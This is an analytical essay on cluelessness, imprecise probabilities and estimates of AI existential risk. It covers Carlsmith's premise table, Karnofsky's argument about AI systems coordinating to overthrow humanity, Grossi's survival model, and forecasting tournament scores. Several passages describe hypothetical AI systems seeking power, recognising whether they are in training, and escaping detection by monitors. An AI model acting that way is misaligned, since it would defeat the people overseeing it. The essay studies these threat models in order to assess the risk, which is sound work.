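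One reader objected that ordinary listeners take a precise number as a sign of expertise. A man in a pub who hears there is a 12.4% chance of famine in Sudan will assume the speaker knows about Sudan. Lewis's added remark about resilience solves this problem only if people repeat it along with the number, and Schukraft worried that people would repeat sentience scores without such remarks.

The remark is also a guess, but it is easier to test than a guess about 2060, because anyone can spend the hour and check. The test shows only whether the number is stable, and the astrologers' client would pass it too.

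In February 2021 Lewis applied the same idea to cluelessness. He said he had a fragile credence that economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-term future. He expected his estimate to change if he studied the question for an hour, a week or a decade, though most of the uncertainty would remain. He thought time was better spent studying growth than slightly improving the count of children saved by bednets, because the answer about growth matters far more. EA, he thought, had probably erred by refining the easy estimates while only guessing at the important ones. Griffes had also recommended studying the big questions, but was much less hopeful that anyone could learn the answers.

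A commenter on Lewis's post did not think this was a good use of anyone's time. The commenter argued that a donor who concluded that bednets matter mainly because they raise growth should look for whatever raises growth most, and that it would be a suspicious coincidence if that turned out to be bednets. The commenter asked for an example, even a hypothetical one, in which worrying about cluelessness would change someone's donation or career.

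### Declining to give a best guess

Lewis and Aird both assume that a person has a best guess to report. Many philosophers deny that thin evidence always supports one, but Elga (2010) defended the assumption in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* with an argument about sequences of bets. Suppose a person can say only that the probability of some claim lies between 30% and 70%. Someone offers her a bet that pays $15 if the claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, and then a second bet with the payoffs reversed. Each bet has a negative expected value at one end of her range, so she may think it reasonable to refuse both. But taking both would earn her $5 whatever happens, and someone with a single precise probability would never refuse both.

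DiGiovanni (2025) replies in *Should you go with your best guess?* that people with imprecise beliefs can avoid such traps. For example, the woman could plan ahead to take both bets, since that beats refusing both under every probability in her range. His post draws on earlier work with Clifton and states the doubts of 2017 much more precisely.

DiGiovanni's main example is a campaign to pause AI development. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might let less careful developers take the lead. Someone who has weighed many such considerations may be unable to say whether a pause would raise or lower existential risk. If forced to guess, she would say "lower", but the answer would feel arbitrary. DiGiovanni thinks she may suspend judgement, which is different from giving each side 50%. He imagines that an open letter for a pause, which had nearly 34,000 signatures, gains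 another 6,000. Someone at exactly 50% who gives the signatories any weight should then favour a pause, while someone who has suspended judgement can consider the new signatures and remain undecided.

He represents her beliefs with a representor, which is a set of probability functions. He then applies the liberal rule from Greaves's paper, usually called maximality, which rules out an act only if some other act does better under every function in the set. The Bayesian of 2017 would tell her to weight the functions and average them. DiGiovanni answers that she will be just as unsure of the weights, much as the donor was unsure about her colleague. Equal weights don't help, because the average then depends on how she divides up the problem.

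However, each end of a range can be as arbitrary as a single number. DiGiovanni accepts this but says that a range is still less arbitrary than a point. Even so, whether a person has a preference at all can depend on an arbitrary choice of where the range ends. If the lower end of the donor's range is 6%, she must fund the campaign, but if it is 4%, she may do either.

Lewis thought that because skilled forecasters give precise answers to hard geopolitical questions and do better than chance, similar guesses about which actions are best should be better than nothing. DiGiovanni points out that refusing to pick a number within a range is not the same as picking one at random, and that nobody has a record of successfully forecasting the far future. The forecasters' record is evidence against giving up precise forecasts altogether, but it can't show how far their skill extends.

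DiGiovanni suggests that once people have suspended judgement, they choose on other moral grounds, such as a duty to end ongoing atrocities like factory farming. Critics find his rule far too permissive. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in 2020 that it allows a donor to give to either the Against Malaria Foundation or the Make-a-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of sick children. According to DiGiovanni, the rule fails to guide people only when they try to improve the whole future. It still guides everyday choices, he argues, because no function in anyone's representor makes wandering blindly into the road safer than using the pavement.

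### The 2026 competition

He later extended this into an argument that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any act to any other, because so many possible consequences have not occurred to them. Griffes had started from much the same worry. In June 2026 the EA Forum announced a competition for critiques of the argument, and readers discussed selected entries that August during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, counted 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, said that no essay had significantly changed their minds and withheld a prize of up to $50,000. Two of the three were judging criticism of their own work or of work close to it, so their verdict should not count for much against the essays.

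Elliott Thornley, who won first place, accepts imprecise probabilities but argues that they still rule out many actions. Suppose a representor contains two probability functions and their mixtures. Act A has an expected value of 0 under one function and 20 under the other, B has 20 and 0, and C has 8 under both. Maximality permits C if it is compared with A and B separately, since each does worse than C under one function. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 10 under both functions, which is better than C under both. Thornley would discard acts like C and choose one that is uniquely best under at least one function. To find such an act, people can use the number they would give if forced to name one, even if they refuse to believe it.

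Clifton thought the argument was neat but that it gave very thin support for an act. A is best under one function but achieves nothing under the other, and in real cases it might be terrible. He would not let such support override other moral views. He also doubted that anyone could tell in practice whether an act is best under at least one function.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that maximality lets a single dissenting probability function overturn the agreement of all the others. He proposed degrees of preference. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two acts' ranges by half their combined width. In expectation, the vaccination campaign would prevent between 2 and 30 deaths, and the clinic exactly 10. The campaign's midpoint is 16 and half its width is 14, so the score is (16 − 10) / 14, or about 0.43 in favour of the campaign. Clifton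 worried that the ends of real ranges are too vague for this, and the result can depend on them. If the campaign's upper limit were 16 deaths instead of 30, its midpoint would be 9 and the formula would favour the clinic.

Impartial Partially, who wrote the other second-place essay, proposed that people set aside everyone for whom they cannot tell which act is better and decide by the interests of the rest. The judges liked the essay's rigour but doubted that its approach would settle many real choices. Michael Dickens, who made the shortlist, argued that altruists should act as if they had precise probabilities, even though they usually don't state them. He accepted rules of thumb as long as they served to maximise expected value.

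*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, another 2026 reply to DiGiovanni, calls it "wildly premature" to treat complete cluelessness as settled and close off further inquiry. That is a fair warning, though DiGiovanni also wants more work on how to decide under such uncertainty. The commenter who asked in 2021 for a case in which any of this would change a career now has at least one. In the discussion thread that includes *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a reader who works on animal welfare wrote that they would have been significantly more likely to work in AI safety without DiGiovanni's posts.

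## What the dispute means for estimates of AI risk

In *What consequences?*, Griffes thought that cluelessness causes less trouble for work on existential risk than for global health or animal welfare. People who work on existential risk can compare all their projects by one criterion, how much each lowers the risk. But he doubted that anyone could produce a believable figure for a particular project.

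His example was the public work on sulphate spraying, which might lead to a treaty or to one government acting alone. Too much spraying could make the planet's surface too cold to live on. He added that secrecy is not clearly safer, because any research programme can leak, and leaked knowledge may do more harm than the same knowledge published openly. He granted that a more detailed study of the strategic situation would make the estimates more believable.

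Suppose publicity has a 4% chance of producing a treaty that lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point, and a 2% chance of prompting a government to act alone, which raises the risk by two points. The expected effects cancel. The publicity does good if the second chance is really 1%, but harm if it is 3%. So someone could be sure that AI poses a 5% risk of extinction and still have no idea whether a given project raises or lowers it.

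In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, the philosopher Friederich (2025) gives reasons to reject the first half of Griffes's view. He argues against Greaves, who has suggested focusing on the long term as a response to complex cluelessness. Friederich distinguishes two kinds of cause. Smoking is an "insensitive" cause of cancer because it has that effect on people in very different circumstances. Helping an old lady across the road is a "sensitive" cause of a particular child's conception because almost any small change would have broken the causal link. He thinks people can ignore the effects of sensitive causes. Complex cluelessness typically arises when several insensitive causes work against each other.

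Researchers can check whether giving away bednets does harm, because if free nets tend to disrupt local markets, they will do so in many places. GiveWell examined this and three other possible harms and concluded that they were unlikely to outweigh the benefits. Nobody can test solar geoengineering in the same way, since even a small trial might weaken the will to cut emissions. Friederich found it hard to think of any project to reduce existential risk that is free of such problems. Cutting nuclear stockpiles might make a first strike more attractive. A cautious company that races ahead in AI to keep careless rivals behind might bring about dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them.

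Friederich is right that a common criterion is little use if nobody can tell how projects score on it. But he doesn't scrutinize near-term charity enough. His main evidence that saving lives will not lead to ecological collapse is that health and incomes have improved for decades, but we can infer little from that about the centuries that worry Greaves. When Buhler and Griffes discussed the spaceship analogy in 2025, Buhler cited Friederich as one reason to doubt that anyone knows how to keep the ship from being destroyed.

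### The steps in the argument

In June 2023 Griffes commented on *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. Karnofsky argues that AI systems would threaten civilisation, even without superhuman intelligence, if they were about as skilled and as numerous as people and set out to overthrow us. He compares them to a large population of skilled humans on another planet who attack us through the internet.

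Griffes liked the comparison and said he was not an AI risk sceptic. But he noticed that Karnofsky assumes the systems coordinate with one another. Griffes thought that bribing officials and deploying military robots on that scale would require something like a central planner with a detailed and constantly updated model of the world. He also thought that many arguments about AI risk rest on an unstated assumption that a system will at some moment "wake up" and understand its situation well enough to start seeking power. He didn't consider this impossible, but he expected attempts to gain power to set off alarms.

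Griffes complained that writers combine these decisive abilities into one broad step about AI becoming more capable. One of his examples was Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Griffes wanted to know which kinds of awareness and planning a system would need for a model of the world as good as the US military's, and how likely current methods are to produce them. He criticised the structure of the argument, but did not say that Carlsmith's numbers were too high or too low, and gave none of his own.

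Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA projects, divides the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. The last two columns below show his first five figures changed by ten percentage points.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 55% | 75% |
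| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

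It would be hard to explain why the third figure should be 40% and not 30% or 50%, yet changes of this size make the total in one column almost seven times larger than in the other. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high inputs, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". Lewis recommends roughly the same approach, giving a number along with a statement of its resilience.

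Griffes's description of the first premise is mostly fair. Carlsmith defines planning and strategic awareness separately, but he gives the whole premise one probability. He discusses coordination between copies of an AI only later, as one of several advantages the AI might have, and gives no probability for it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) partly does what Griffes wanted. It adapts Carlsmith's argument and separates out the claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training.

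A longer list of premises does not necessarily mean a lower risk. If someone adds coordination as a seventh premise and gives it 80%, the total falls from 5.1% to 4.1%. But if systems with all the other abilities could almost certainly coordinate too, the new premise should get nearly 100% and the total hardly changes. Carlsmith warned that people find it hard to imagine fully what they would believe if the earlier premises were true, and that they hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Both habits lower the totals that long lists produce. The catastrophe could also happen in a way that the premises leave out. But a short list can hide steps that all have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he deliberately kept his numbers consistent.

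Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows that the structure can change the result even for someone who knows nothing about any of the steps. He starts from the model in *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025). In it, humanity survives if any one of four things happens: technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, the AI's goals turn out to be safe, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

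Grossi points out that people would probably use AI to monitor AI, which works only if the monitoring AI has safe goals. If half the methods of detection depend on this, the chance of doom rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third depend on it and another third depend on a ban, the chance is 10.4%. He then adds a layer for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If this layer has a 50% chance of working, it cuts the original 6.25% to 3.1%. If it contains four separate ways of surviving, each with a 50% chance, the figure falls to 0.4%.

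This is the problem of "something else" again, since nobody can know how much probability to leave for it. Grossi goes too far in concluding that we probably cannot give the chance of doom either a number or a range without some assumption about the unknown layer. His figures vary so widely because he assumes total ignorance and then changes how he divides up the possibilities. Sensitivity to that division is a well-known weakness of the principle of indifference. Carlsmith had reasons for his percentages, even if those reasons were not strong enough to settle the numbers.

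### The people who make the estimates

Carlsmith mentioned another reason for caution. He and the people he talked to most about AI were heavily selected for being worried about it.

In a 2022 list of EA's possible blind spots, Griffes wrote that image management at organisations such as 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy works against robust internal criticism, and that internal critics get little support. He also found it curious, and perhaps concerning, that people drawn to EA have such similar personalities. He did not say that any of this had raised or lowered estimates of AI risk.

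He came closer to that subject in a February 2023 forum thread called *How effective altruists ignored risk*. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by the major EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, had collapsed three months earlier. Griffes had shared a critical article by Zoe Cremer, which he thought made the same point as the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had observed that hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund, which gave away FTX money, saw the danger to the fund itself, though they were as close to it as anyone could be. He therefore doubted that they could predict existential risks, which involve far more complex and distant systems. Cowen preferred to invest in talent and good institutions, much as Griffes had recommended in 2018.

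Jan Kulveit, another forum member, replied that Sequoia Capital, SoftBank and Temasek had billions at stake, did their due diligence, and missed the problems at FTX too. He thought it would be odd to expect people who specialise in giving money away to judge an exchange's finances better than professional investors. Griffes answered that the investors were in a hot market, where they could lose the deal by looking too closely. He said prominent effective altruists had much deeper relationships with FTX's staff, because they had mentored Bankman-Fried and helped the company grow over many years. He added that the entire EA project is based on the assumption that it can work things out better than older institutions.

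Kulveit said this might apply to Bankman-Fried's advisers, but not to the ordinary effective altruists Cremer described meeting at a party. Griffes later wrote that he had aimed most of his criticism at the mentors, and that he didn't really know who had known what. Lukas Gloor liked the point about relationships but saw no substance in the last point, because EA tries to work on what other institutions neglect, not to do their work better.

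Griffes's answer about the mentors is good, but it gives his case on AI little support. Failing to notice that a friend is reckless with money is quite different from misjudging a technology. The people around FTX also saw too little risk, so their mistake doesn't support the view that EA exaggerates dangers. At most, the episode is a reason to trust their estimates less, whether high or low.

### How the forecasts have scored

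Griffes said that people judge how believable an estimate is by how well it predicts the future. The Forecasting Research Institute has since applied that test to people who estimate existential risk. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records.

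In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best exercise of its kind, and use its results to argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI mean little. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Participants were paid for persuading others, but few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

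By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
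| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster AI progress leaves less time to make AI safe, so the superforecasters have some reason to raise their estimates of extinction risk. But this doesn't show that the experts are closer to the truth about extinction. Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in green technology, and they were less accurate there. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat the simple rule of predicting no change.

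The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had different views about long-term risks, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if either group deserved trust, it was the superforecasters, but these scores give little reason to prefer their forecasts on AI. The scores don't show that the experts' 3% is right either. More questions will be settled in 2030.

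### Using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, accept that people can in principle assign a probability to a unique event, but they object to governments restricting people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that without data or a theory, a forecaster can only guess.

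They think a forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much, because it cannot show whether the forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the events' probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show from Brier scores that the other forecaster is better.

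This overstates the difficulty, since anyone looking for this fault can test forecasters on rare events alone. If someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none happens, the figure was probably too high, because a correct figure would have produced that result only about 5% of the time. But the test would not show whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI, so it does not answer their main objection.

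Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in defense of forecasting in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asked by how much. She also thought forecasts help track how a risk changes. For example, newspapers contradicted one another in the winter of 2021–22 about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Metaculus users put the chance at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

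Ukraine is a favourable case, because the answer came within weeks and there was news almost every day. One of Hickman's AI examples contains a mistake. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction at about one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if that happened. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's starting figure. Stating the numbers makes the mistake easy to find, which is a point in her favour, but the example also shows how easily invented probabilities contradict each other.

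Some decisions do not need a precise figure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials behind their concerns. On this view, rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much AI risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth, without predicting the risk itself. If the limit were 0.1%, the median expert's and the median superforecaster's estimates would both exceed it, and the planner could ignore the gap between them. A limit of 1% would fall between the two estimates, so the planner would have to decide which to believe.

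*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends replacing the single probability with two numbers, belief and plausibility. In the usual form of this method, belief is the share of the evidence that supports a claim, and plausibility is the share that doesn't count against it. If 10% of the evidence supports a catastrophe, 60% counts against it and the rest is unclear, belief is 10% and plausibility is 40%. These two numbers show the uncertainty more openly than an average would, but a planner who accepts a risk of up to 20% still can't tell whether the risk is too high.

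Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. One reader answered that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also do well if it is high. Another pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how far a policy would change the risk. For an asteroid, one can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody acts and then ask what deflecting it would achieve. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work on making their systems controllable as part of making a good product. A legislator who accepted the experts' 3% would still not know whether a pause in AI development would lower the risk to 2% or raise it to 5%.
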